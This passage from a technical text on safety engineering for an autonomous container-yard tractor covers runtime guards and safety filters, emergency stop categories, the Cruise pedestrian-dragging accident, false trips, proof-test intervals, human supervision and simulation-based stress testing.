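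In *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (2023), Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues tested a similar calculation on a full-size electric delivery van. Their guard computed a zone around the van from its speed and steering angle, so the zone lengthened at higher speeds and curved when the van turned. If the laser scanners found an obstacle in the zone, the guard applied the emergency brake. On a test track in Braunschweig, they drove the van towards static obstacles at roughly 5 to 20 km/h, close to the tractor's speed, and it stopped at least 1 m short.

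They adjusted the zone until the van achieved this, so the result shows that the method can work on that track but does not establish the pfd. They also had to filter out stray laser readings that would have stopped the van for no reason. Such a filter can make the van less safe, because a few weak readings may come from a person's leg.

### Filters that adjust the command

A safety filter takes the planner's command and passes on the closest command that keeps the machine in the recoverable set. For a small error, this is less drastic than handing over to a controller that only brakes. With a stack 4 m ahead, for example, the tractor's dry-weather figures allow a speed of up to 3 m/s, at which it would travel 1.5 m during the delay and 1.5 m while braking, leaving a 1 m margin. The filter would leave a command of 2 m/s unchanged and reduce a command of 5 m/s to 3 m/s.

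Hobbs and colleagues treat filters and Simplex switching as two forms of run-time assurance, their general term for a mechanism that alters a controller's unsafe commands during operation. They distinguish latched systems, which keep the backup in control until the machine meets a release condition, from unlatched systems, which return control as soon as the machine is safe again. A latched stop delays the machine longer, but it prevents the planner from immediately driving at the same person again.

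The second machine in the study by Nesti and colleagues was a small four-wheeled rover whose guard combined a simple filter with a latched stop. A neural network drove the rover along a corridor, while the guard used distances measured by laser to define three zones. The guard limited the speed to 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1 m/s in the middle one. In the inner zone, it stopped the rover until a person acknowledged the stop. The researchers found these limits by experiment because the wheels slid on the smooth floor. They then drove the rover toward a wall at nearly its top speed of 3 m/s to check that it stopped in time. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the guard triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds.

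The case for the side zones was weaker. The corridor was only about two metres wide, and cautious zones would have caused many needless stops, so the researchers made them smaller. They justified this partly on the grounds that the network's output could not exceed 1 m/s, so the guard's protection at the sides depended on a property of the controller it was guarding. In another experiment, a simulated attacker doubled the network's output, which allowed it to exceed 1 m/s. The guard still limited the speed and the rover finished the course, but one successful run does not show that the smaller zones are adequate without the original limit on the network's output.

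Engineers can calculate a filter's recoverable set in advance, which leaves little to compute during operation but becomes intractable for complicated machines. Alternatively, the filter can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state and check whether it ends safely. Musau and colleagues used a related method to decide when to switch controllers on a one-tenth-scale racing car. Their program calculated every position the car could reach in the next second, allowing for uncertainty about its motion, and the safe controller took over if any of those positions overlapped an obstacle. The program had 25 milliseconds for each calculation.

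One second was enough because the car could stop within that time at speeds below 1.5 m/s. The tractor would need a prediction of at least 2.5 seconds. Uncertainty grows with the length of the prediction, so the guard would raise more false alarms. The program ran on ordinary Linux, which does not guarantee that a calculation finishes on time, and Musau and colleagues accepted an occasional missed deadline. In the tractor, each miss that delayed braking would count towards the guard's pfd.

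Hobbs and colleagues point out that a properly verified filter keeps the system safe whatever the primary controller does, so engineers need not verify the filter again when that controller changes. This would help the port, which may retrain its planner every few months. However, the guarantee holds only as far as the mathematical model matches the real machine. A retrained planner may also require the unchanged filter to intervene more often or in harder situations. Hobbs and colleagues accept that the primary controller still needs some evidence of its own.

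### Checking the backup's plan during operation

A controller that only brakes is easy to verify, but some machines can't stop. For a group of aircraft on crossing paths, the safe manoeuvre may be as hard to compute as the original plan. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes a system that checks each backup plan just before the plan might be needed, instead of requiring proof that the backup controller is safe.

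The system starts with a stored plan that it has already checked, such as braking to a halt and staying there. In each cycle, the complex controller proposes its next command, and the backup controller adds commands that should lead from there to safety. A decision module simulates the whole sequence, allowing for every disturbance in its model. If the sequence is safe indefinitely, the module carries out the first command and stores the rest as the new backup plan. If the sequence is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the module discards the sequence and carries out the next command of the old plan.

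The system is provably safe because it begins with a safe plan and the module only replaces a safe plan with another safe plan, so it always has one to follow. The proof doesn't require either controller to be correct. But it would also apply to a module that rejected every proposal, so Mehmood and colleagues add a second theorem about when the complex controller keeps control. They call a command recoverable if a permanently safe plan still exists after it, whatever disturbance occurs. If the complex controller proposes only recoverable commands, the backup always finds a safe plan where one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan, then the module never overrides the complex controller. These conditions are hard to meet, and a real system that doesn't meet them will interrupt its planner unnecessarily.

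In one simulation, neural networks flew 15 F-16 aircraft across a circle. Two aircraft collided when the networks flew without the decision module. When the module was added, all 15 crossed while staying 1,500 feet apart, moving much like traffic on a roundabout.

The tractor could use the same method to steer around an obstacle instead of always braking. However, the method removes only the need to trust the backup controller. The decision module, like the action guard, still relies on perception to locate people.

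### Eight ways to arrange the guards

Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight architectures, which differ mainly in where the guards get their information. They call an architecture assurable if engineers could use conventional methods to justify strong confidence in it.

| | Arrangement | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI perception and planning with no guard | Not assured |
| 2 | As 1, with a conventional backup guard | Assurable, if crude sensing is enough for the task |
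| 3 | As 1, with an action guard that uses the planner's world model | Not assurable |
| 4 | Action guard as in 3, plus a backup guard | Assurable because of the backup guard |
| 5 | As 3, but the guard has its own AI perception and world model | Not assurable |
| 6 | Two different AI perception systems build one world model for planner and guard | Weakly assurable |
| 7 | As 6, plus a backup guard | Assurable, with some confidence that the backup will rarely have to act |
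| 8 | As 7, with several specialised backup guards and a detector that selects one | Assurable if the detector is |

The tractor has architecture 4. Its action guard shares the planner's world model, so the port could assure the guard only by showing the model is accurate enough. To show this, the port would need a statement of what the model must contain, a list of the errors that could lead to harm, and evidence that the perception software avoids those errors. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that developers of learned perception typically have none of these.

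Engineers can assure a geofence, such as the airspace boundary for an unmanned aircraft, because the guard uses only the vehicle's own position and does not have to recognise anything. A geofence around the yard would keep the tractor off the public road, but it would not protect a mechanic inside the fence because it does not detect people.

Bloomfield and Rushby see little benefit in giving the action guard its own AI perception, as in architecture 5, without a comparison between the guard's model and the planner's. The guard may detect the mechanic when the planner's cameras miss her, but the guard's model might be the faulty one. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable than single ones, but nobody has a feasible way to show how much any particular pair gains, since a scene that confuses one perception system may well confuse the other.

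Architecture 6 combines the two perception systems before the planner or guard uses their results. Bloomfield and Rushby favour a method in which the world model predicts what each sensor should report next, and the system corrects the model when the prediction is wrong. A vehicle that vanishes from view would produce a large error and prompt a search for whatever is hiding it. But predictions and sensor reports can also agree because both miss the same object. If a system can't detect white trucks against clouds, it will neither predict nor report one, and the error will stay small until the vehicle hits it.

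Architecture 8 makes backup guards less crude by fitting each one to a narrow set of conditions. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a car might use radar and emergency braking in traffic, but longer-range cameras and gentler speed control on a motorway. The detector that chooses between the guards becomes critical, because an error would select the wrong one. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers could conceivably assure such a detector. This is still a conjecture for roads, but it looks feasible in the yard, because the crane lane and the open lanes are in fixed places and the tractor's position would be enough to tell them apart.

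Even a well-assured backup guard covers only the hazards its designers built it to handle. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories, many of which forward braking would not address. They also cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and useless against sideways collisions at junctions. The tractor's forward scanner likewise does nothing when the trailer swings across a walkway in a tight turn. The opposing argument is that accidents begin in many ways but allow only a few last-second responses, mainly braking and swerving. A guard might then need only to detect an imminent collision and choose the right response. The tractor would still need sensors facing every direction in which it or its trailer can move.

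### Letting the guard use the planner's output

Backup guards brake too often partly because they can't tell a container beside the lane from one in it. The planner's perception can usually make that distinction, but safety standards discourage a guard from using unverified AI output. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) try to work out when an exception is acceptable.

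Their guard finds obstacles by applying geometry to laser readings. It is guaranteed to detect any obstacle above a minimum height. That height increases with distance, which determines the highest speed at which the car can still stop in time. The guard also gets the lane's position from the car's neural network. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, eases off the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores anything further away.

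Bansal and colleagues allow the guard to use lane detection because, by their definition, it is independent of obstacle detection, since neither uses the other's output. They prohibit the guard from using anything that feeds into the network's obstacle detection, because one fault could then disable both the network and its guard. They also prohibit it from using outputs that depend on obstacle detection, because that would create a loop that their analysis does not cover.

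They tested the design in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each arrangement. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the unguarded car collided in every run. The guarded cars never collided, but emergency braking ended all their runs before they reached the destination. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the car finished one of ten runs with a guard that lacked lane information and seven of ten with a guard that had it. In a separate simulator, the guard sent the obstacle's position back to a planner that could use it, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

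The increase from one run to seven shows that lane information can remove many needless stops. The collision results are weaker evidence, because ten runs without a collision are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true collision rate as high as one in four. The experiments also assumed static obstacles, working sensors and correct lane detection.

The definition of independence is also too narrow for a safety case because it leaves out common-cause failures. In the simulated car, one network produced both the lanes and the obstacles from the same sensors, so glare could corrupt both. Bansal and colleagues exclude such double failures from their guarantee, but their equations show how these failures raise the risk of an accident. Suppose, for illustration, that a lane error causes an accident on its own with probability 0.2, that a missed obstacle does so with probability 0.8 when there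 is no guard, and that a lane error makes the guard fail with probability 0.5. If both errors occur, the chance of an accident is 0.84 with no guard, 0.2 with a guard that does not use lane data, and 0.52 with a guard that does.

Because the port's lanes don't move, a better option there is for the backup guard to take them from a surveyed map and locate the tractor with conventional positioning equipment. The guard would then distinguish the lane from the stacks without using the planner's perception.

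### Supervisors already in service

US Air Force F-16s have carried an automatic ground-collision avoidance system since 2014. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 incident over Arizona in which a student pilot lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times, and at about the third call the system took control, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

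The design closely follows the Simplex pattern: the system predicts a collision, performs one simple manoeuvre and otherwise leaves the pilot in control. Its task is easier than that of the tractor's guard, because the ground can't suddenly appear from behind a container the way a person can. Every guard has to compromise between intervening early and interrupting normal operation. This one intervenes late because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would want it switched off if it interrupted them too often.

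Automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars is a more familiar example. In both cases, the supervisor guards against human errors, such as a pilot losing consciousness or a driver looking at a phone. A learned planner may instead misidentify something that any person would recognise, and drive at it. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that human accidents are not necessarily good models for the failures of an autonomous system. The port can use these systems as evidence that the mechanism works, but a pfd measured on human errors would not apply to its planner.

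### An independence checklist

The backup guard can share a weakness with the planner or the action guard in at least six places. The last column of this checklist gives the port's answers for its tractor.

| | Question | Tractor |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Does the guard have its own sensors, preferably of a different kind? | It has its own laser scanner, but heavy rain can also degrade the planner's cameras |
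| Computing | Would the guard keep working if the planner's computer crashed or an attacker controlled it? | Yes, it runs on a separate controller with no network connection |
| Power | Does the guard have its own supply, and what happens if that fails? | It has its own battery, and the brakes apply if power is lost |
| Software team | Did different people write the guard, with different tools and libraries? | Different people did, but both teams use the scanner maker's software |
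| Training data | Did anyone train or tune the guard on the planner's data? | The guard has no learned parts, but engineers tuned its noise filter on the planner's recordings |
| Requirements | Did both teams work from the same list of hazards? | Yes |

The rover built by Nesti and colleagues shows why these questions need separate answers. Their software divided one computer into two isolated parts, one for the neural network and one for the guard. Each had its own processor cores, memory and ports, and only the network's part had internet access. This strongly protects the guard against software faults and attacks that start on the network's side. But both parts ran on a single chip, so a fault in the chip or its power supply could stop both. They also used the same version of Linux and relied on one laser scanner, whose readings the guard processed before passing them to the network. The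 researchers chose a single board partly to save space and power, which makes sense on a small rover. In a safety case, these shared components would rule out multiplying the failure probabilities of the two parts as if they were independent.

The shared requirements are the tractor's most serious weakness, because separate hardware can't compensate for a hazard that both teams overlooked. Suppose the shared list describes people in the yard as standing or walking. The planner's team trains the network on pictures of upright people, and the guard's team mounts the scanner at waist height. Both teams meet their requirements, but neither system detects a mechanic lying beside a trailer. The port could have a third group draw up its own list of hazards, without seeing the first, and compare the two before anyone decides where to mount the scanner.

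## Stopping the system without creating a new hazard

The tractor's backup guard can only brake, so the port has to show that braking leaves people safer than before. It nearly always does in the open lanes, but it may not beneath a crane that is lowering a container. The port therefore needs to specify what may trigger a stop, what state the tractor must reach, how long that may take and who may restart it.

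Industrial robots accept an emergency stop, which a person triggers, usually with a button, and a protective stop, which can come from a sensor that detects someone in the work area. The robot manual in ManualsLib's *Robot stopping functions* rules out using the emergency stop in place of other safeguards. A button helps only if someone notices the danger and can press it in time, so the port fits buttons to the tractor but does not count them as reducing risk in its risk budget. The tractor also stops if the backup guard loses power or the scanner sends no data, so a broken cable causes a needless stop instead of leaving the tractor unguarded.

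The port can borrow its restart rule from ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops. As iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* summarises it, the stop command stays in force until someone resets it by hand where it was triggered. The reset only permits a restart, which takes a separate action. Whoever resets the tractor is therefore standing next to it and can look under the trailer first.

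### Three ways to stop a machine

Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations* describes the three categories of stop in the American machinery standard NFPA 79. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors at once. A category 1 stop uses power to bring the machine to a controlled halt, then cuts it. A category 2 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt but leaves the power on. ISO 13850 allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. After a category 2 stop, a software fault could set the machine moving again.

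A category 0 stop needs the fewest working parts, but it doesn't control how the machine stops. According to the robot manual in ManualsLib's *Glossaries*, an arm keeps to its programmed path in a category 1 stop but may leave it in a category 0 stop, because each joint brakes as fast as it can. Losing power can also injure someone. OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, warns that an arm can drop on a worker if a hydraulic line leaks and the pressure falls.

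On the tractor, a category 0 stop would cut the drive and clamp the brakes. On a wet surface, the wheels could lock and the trailer could swing into the next lane. A category 1 stop avoids this by controlling the brakes for the two seconds it takes to halt from 6 m/s, but the brake controller has to keep working throughout. The port could use category 1 and have the guard clamp the brakes if the tractor isn't slowing as it should. Category 2 is for routine pauses, such as waiting for a crane.

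### Systems that can't simply stop

A lathe can readily be made safe by stopping it, and so can the tractor in most of the yard. Stopping is not always safe for other machines. An aircraft in flight has no safe state until it lands, and a car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. A two-legged robot needs power to stay upright, so cutting the power may make it fall on the person the shutdown was meant to protect.

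Machines that cannot safely stop at once need a fail-operational design, which keeps working after a failure, perhaps at reduced capability, long enough to reach a safe state. This usually means a second set of computers, power supplies and controls. How reliable the second set has to be depends on how long the machine needs it. If it fails on average once in 10,000 hours, a car that needs 30 seconds to reach the hard shoulder has about an 8 × 10⁻⁷ chance of losing it on the way. For an aircraft three hours from an airport, the chance is about 3 × 10⁻⁴, or 360 times as high. Both figures assume that the second set was working when the first failed and that no single cause disabled both. The mechanism that detects the failure and switches over can also fail, so the risk budget should include it separately.

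For automated road vehicles, the usual target is a minimal risk condition, the stopped or reduced state that a vehicle enters when it can't go on safely. The name overstates the requirement. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the industry's definition requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces crash risk, not one that makes it as low as possible. A draft amendment to the UN's global technical regulation, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with the more accurate "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". Another proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would have the text describe how a driving system responds to failures, whether by fallback, redundancy, diverse systems or switching off automated functions.

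The robotaxi company Cruise graded its cars' responses by the severity of the failure. A technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, lists five degraded states. In the first two, the car could finish its shift or its current trip. In the third, it pulled over. In the fourth, a secondary system slowed it gradually while steering it away from places such as junctions, and in the fifth, it stopped quickly in its lane. A car that has lost more of its capabilities has less choice about where to stop, so a severe failure can leave it in a dangerous place.

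### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car began braking a quarter of a second before it reached her, hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her roughly 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

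Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the accident. The car's software selected its response partly based on the estimated location of the impact. It was no longer tracking the woman accurately, so it registered a side impact and selected a pull-over instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the pull-over should have ended, but the map had mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not treat the position as acceptable. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them.

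The manoeuvre was meant to reduce risk, but the car dragged her until a monitor for wheel faults happened to stop it. Her body resisted the car's motion and made one wheel turn out of step with the others. The car registered this as a malfunction, entered a degraded state 5.8 seconds after the impact, and came to rest three seconds later. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

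Pulling over after a minor collision can prevent a second one, but the car needs an accurate picture of its surroundings just after an impact, when that picture is least reliable. In this case the car's own bodywork blocked much of its laser sensors' view of the woman. A fallback that moves the vehicle therefore needs its own hazard analysis and tests, including tests of scenarios where someone is under the vehicle.

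Even a rare fault in the fallback can use up a risk budget. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covered 950 driving systems, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. At an average of 25 mph, that is between 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or 25 to 250 times the tractor's entire allowance. Cruise said its software update would have kept the car still in this accident, but that is a narrower claim than saying the car would detect anyone trapped beneath it.

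Koopman proposes a stricter rule, that the vehicle should not move at all until it is clear where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who might be underneath. He considers a brief wait for remote staff worth the disruption. He conjectures that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to clear the road quickly. He also advises readers to assume that the published investigation, which Cruise commissioned and partly redacted, puts the company in the best possible light. Even so, it includes the most damaging comparison, Exponent's conclusion that an alert human driver would have known that something had hit the car and would not have driven on without investigating.

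The port can apply Koopman's rule more easily than a robotaxi company, whose stopped vehicles can delay ambulances, because a stopped tractor delays only containers. The port's specification might read as follows.

| Event | Required response | Time allowed from 6 m/s | Who may restart the tractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner detects an obstacle, no contact | Category 1 stop in the lane | 2.5 s | Remote supervisor, after checking the cameras |
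| Known or suspected contact | Category 1 stop, then no movement | 2.5 s | Someone standing at the tractor |
| Someone presses an emergency button | Category 1 stop | 2.5 s | Someone at the tractor, after resetting the button |
| Dense fog | Slow drive to the nearest bay, then category 1 stop | 60 s | Remote supervisor, once the fog clears |

The crane lane remains a problem, because a stationary tractor may be under a descending container. The port can connect the tractor's stop signal to the crane, which stops the container too, without having to move the tractor. The stop must also allow for rescue. In San Francisco, emergency crews asked Cruise's remote staff to keep the car in place while they freed the woman. The EU's machinery rules require a machine's instructions to explain what to do after an accident and how to unblock the machine safely. The tractor's brakes clamp when it loses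 power, so rescuers need a way to release them by hand.

### The cost of false trips

A false trip is a stop when nobody is in danger. The port's budget assumes one dangerous plan, and so one real demand on the guards, every 10,000 operating hours. If the guards also stop the tractor needlessly once every 100 hours, there are 100 false trips for each real demand, or 1,000 false trips and ten real demands a year across the fleet. The action guard handles nine of those ten demands, which leaves one for the backup guard. If the backup guard causes all the false trips, it causes about 1,000 for each real demand it faces.

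False trips can also injure people. At 10⁻² false trips per hour, if one in a million ended with a tractor hitting someone, perhaps because its trailer swung round, these collisions would occur at a rate of 10⁻² × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸ per hour, which equals the whole target. *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024) reports that Cruise recalled software in up to 1,194 vehicles in August 2024 because it could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind. The notice describes the needless braking itself as a crash risk.

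Managers who see 100 pointless stops for each useful one will want a less sensitive guard. Suppose engineers make the guard wait for three more sweeps of the scanner, or 0.3 seconds, before it accepts that an object is real. The guard then rejects more rain and drifting plastic, but the delay grows from 0.5 to 0.8 seconds, and the tractor needs 10.8 m to stop from 6 m/s on a dry surface. If the guard still triggers at 10 m, the tractor hits a stationary person at about 2.2 m/s. The guard is still in place and will pass tests at lower speeds, but it can no longer stop the tractor in time at full speed.

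Operators may also switch the guard off. Machine builders allow this in a controlled form called muting, which deactivates a presence sensor during part of a robot's cycle. OSHA tells its inspectors to check that nobody has disabled or removed a safeguard before workers are exposed to the robot. The tractor works 5,000 hours a year, so switching the guard off for five of them adds 10⁻³ to the guard's average pfd, which is its entire allowance in the risk budget. The port should log every bypass and have the tractor creep or stand still until the guard is back on. Reducing false trips at their source, for instance with the surveyed map of the lanes, is better because it does not make the guard slower to react to a person.

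### Faults that nobody notices

A false trip shows that something is wrong, but a guard can also fail without any sign. If a brake valve sticks open, for instance, the tractor drives normally, and nobody discovers the fault until the guard has to act or a technician tests it.

The average pfd from such faults is easy to estimate. Let λ be the rate of dangerous faults that nobody would notice in normal operation, and let *T* be the number of hours between tests. If the guard was working after its last test, the chance that it has failed *t* hours later is about λ*t*. That chance climbs steadily from zero to λ*T* just before the next test, so on average it is:

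pfd ≈ λ*T* ÷ 2

With λ at 10⁻⁶ per hour and a test every 1,000 hours, the pfd is 10⁻⁶ × 1,000 ÷ 2, or 5 × 10⁻⁴. The approximation holds as long as λ*T* is much smaller than 1.

| Hours between tests | pfd from unnoticed faults | Share of the 10⁻³ allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5% |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 50% |
| 2,000 | 10⁻³ | 100% |
| 5,000 (one year) | 2.5 × 10⁻³ | 250% |

Testing every 1,000 hours, or about five times a year, leaves half the allowance for everything else, including design mistakes, which this formula does not cover. For example, a guard with the wrong trigger distance for a wet yard may pass every dry-weather test.

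The formula also assumes that each test finds every fault. Suppose the tests find 90% of dangerous faults, and the rest remain until an overhaul after three years, or 15,000 hours. The detected faults contribute 0.9 × 5 × 10⁻⁴, or 4.5 × 10⁻⁴. The missed faults contribute 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ × 15,000 ÷ 2, or 7.5 × 10⁻⁴. The total, 1.2 × 10⁻³, exceeds the allowance, and most of it comes from the missed 10%. A brake test at the start of each shift would not reveal a scanner that can no longer detect dark clothing, so technicians also need to place a dark target in front of the tractor.

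Testing can also introduce faults. If technicians leave the guard switched off after one test in 1,000, and nobody notices until the next test, this adds another 10⁻³ to the probability that the guard fails when needed. Testing more often would not reduce that figure. The guard should therefore prevent the tractor from moving until someone switches the guard back on.

### Human and remote supervisors

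A person can also act as a supervisor, from the cab, beside the machine or in a control room. The port's operators need to consider how quickly that person would react, whether she would be paying attention, and how many machines she has to watch.

A person is usually too slow to do the backup guard's job. The analysis that Cruise filed cites published research giving average response times of 1.1 to 1.6 seconds for attentive drivers who expect a hazard, and about 2 to 3 seconds for drivers who meet an unexpected one at night. At 6 m/s, the tractor would travel 12 to 18 m in those 2 to 3 seconds, before the brakes began to act. If a mechanic appeared 10 m ahead, the tractor would hit her at full speed, while the backup guard would stop it 1 m short. Human supervision works better when the machine is slow. OSHA gives a limit of 250 mm per second for a robot while a worker programs it by hand,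 so the arm moves at most 75 cm in 3 seconds. The worker may also hold an enabling device, a three-position switch that allows movement only in the middle position. The robot stops if she lets go or clenches her hand in alarm.

Supervising from a distance adds more delay. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car quickly, within five seconds of the impact, but the dragging had already begun. The tractor would travel 30 m in that time. A remote supervisor therefore can't prevent most collisions, and the port should not count her as another guard when it multiplies failure probabilities in the risk budget.

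People find it harder to stay attentive when almost nothing happens. If the 20 tractors all work the same 5,000 hours a year, only one dangerous plan a year gets past the action guard. A supervisor watching for it would have to stay alert for all 5,000 hours, while learning from about 1,000 false trips that stops are harmless.

One false trip every five hours, at ten minutes each, takes up about 3% of her time, which is manageable unless a single event stops many tractors at once. If false trips became ten times as frequent, they would take up a third of her time, and a third of all stops would begin while she was still dealing with another. She would then be under pressure to approve restarts without looking properly.

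People are more useful once the machine has stopped, because a few seconds no longer matter and someone must decide whether it may move again. Koopman argues that a safety driver in the Cruise car could have prevented the dragging, and perhaps the first impact. Exponent's findings support him on the dragging, but the firm concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact.

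According to HMS Networks, which makes industrial communications equipment, the EU's Machinery Regulation requires autonomous mobile machinery sold there, including tractors, to let a supervisor receive information about it and stop it safely from a distance. The UN's road rules also require remote shut-off. The supervisor also needs instructions for what to do after an accident. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, although the remote staff had seen and heard the collision, and a bystander made the call. The port's specification should therefore name who calls an ambulance and require the tractor to stay locked until someone has looked underneath it.

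## Searching for failures in simulation

The port's risk budget allows the tractor's planner one dangerous plan per thousand encounters with a pedestrian. The port can check this figure safely only in simulation, and it will need separate evidence that the simulated failures match real ones.

### Three tasks for a simulator

Testers can vary anything in the simulated surroundings, such as where a person walks, how hard it rains and how much noise the sensors pick up. Engineers call these variations disturbances. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) distinguish three tasks. Falsification looks for any sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failure whose disturbances are most probable in the real surroundings. Failure probability estimation estimates how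 often the system would fail if disturbances occurred as often as they do in reality. The last two tasks need a model of how probable the disturbances are, which the port could base on yard records or expert judgement.

| Task | Possible result for the tractor | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | The tractor hits a clerk who turns back at dusk in heavy rain | The system can fail in this way |
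| Most-likely failure analysis | The likeliest collision found involves a mechanic stepping out between stacks | Engineers have dealt with the likeliest failures that the search found |
| Failure probability estimation | The tractor hits someone in one encounter in a million | The failure rate is within the budget, if the model of disturbances is right |

A single simulated collision refutes the claim that the tractor never hits anyone in the simulated yard. A search that finds no collisions is much weaker evidence that the claim is true, because it may have missed the scenarios that lead to them. The number of collisions found can also be misleading. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, so a thousand simulated collisions may be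 slight variations of one.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, note that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the probability of every other failure. But the limit applies to each failure separately, not to their total probability. If the most likely collision has a probability of 10⁻⁹ per encounter, and a million others are nearly as likely, the tractor will hit someone in almost one encounter in a thousand. The search may also have missed the most likely failure, since Koren and colleagues acknowledge that their method can settle on a less likely one.

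Only failure probability estimation produces a figure for the risk budget, and that figure depends on the model of disturbances. If people step out from between the stacks ten times as often as in the model, the true rate of those collisions is ten times the estimate. The three tasks overlap, because a program that maps where a system fails, and how likely each failure is, also finds individual failures and can pick out the likeliest. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) describes a single method for all three.

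### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure by treating the search as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of decisions in which each affects the next situation. At each time step, a learning program called the adversary chooses the disturbances, the simulator advances, and the adversary receives a numerical reward. The adversary can't alter the software under test or send it commands.

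In one example from Koren and colleagues, a car travelling at 11.2 m/s starts 35 m from a crosswalk while a pedestrian walks towards its path at 1 m/s. The adversary controls the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors. It could make the pedestrian hesitate while making the sensors report her as slightly farther away than she is.

If the reward depended only on collisions, the adversary would find many that no system could prevent. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment. They therefore reward likely disturbances as well as failures:

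reward at each step = log *p*(*x* | *s*)

reward at the end = *R* if the system has failed, or −*d* if it has not

Here *p*(*x* | *s*) is the probability of the chosen disturbance *x* in situation *s*, *R* is a fixed bonus, and *d* is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to a failure. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely sequence of disturbances has the highest total step reward. Subtracting the miss distance helps the adversary learn from runs without a failure, because a run that misses a person by 1 m scores higher than one that misses by 5 m.

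Suppose that a simulated encounter in the yard has five steps and that *R* is 100. The table compares three runs, using natural logarithms.

| Run | Probability of each step | Step rewards | End reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary walk, tractor misses by 2 m | 0.5 five times | −3.5 | −2 | −5.5 |
| Ordinary walk, then a sudden leap backwards, collision | 0.5 four times, 0.001 once | −9.7 | 100 | 90.3 |
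| Hesitant walk, collision | 0.2 five times | −8.0 | 100 | 92.0 |

The hesitant walk scores highest because it is about five times as likely as the leap. It is also more useful to engineers, since people in a container yard often hesitate and rarely leap backwards. The bonus *R* has to be large. If it were zero, the ordinary walk would score best and the adversary would learn to produce harmless encounters.

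Simulators often include software whose internal state can't be read, as might be true of the scanner maker's code in the yard. Lee and colleagues get around this by having the adversary choose seeds, the starting numbers for the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the adversary can return to a promising point without knowing the simulator's internal state, and engineers can later replay the failure. The adversary builds a tree of the seed sequences it has tried and explores the most rewarding branches more often. It also gives a bonus to rarely tried branches, which makes it less likely to settle on one failure too early.

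### Stress tests of aircraft collision avoidance

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision and tells them to climb or descend. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They drew 100 starting positions for pairs of aircraft from a statistical model of American radar data and ran 2,000 search iterations from each. The adversary controlled how the pilots flew, except that when the system told pilots to climb or descend, they always obeyed after a delay of three or five seconds.

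The adversary produced near-collisions from 18 of the 100 starting positions. In a separate test with three aircraft, it did so from 25 of 100. Some of these failures required very unlikely flying, such as a pilot manoeuvring hard in the wrong direction before obeying an instruction. Others pointed to a weakness in the design of ACAS X, which coordinated aircraft in pairs. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three received conflicting messages. The system then told them all to follow the same climb rate, so they kept closing without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem, but the adversary had found it without using information about how ACAS X worked.

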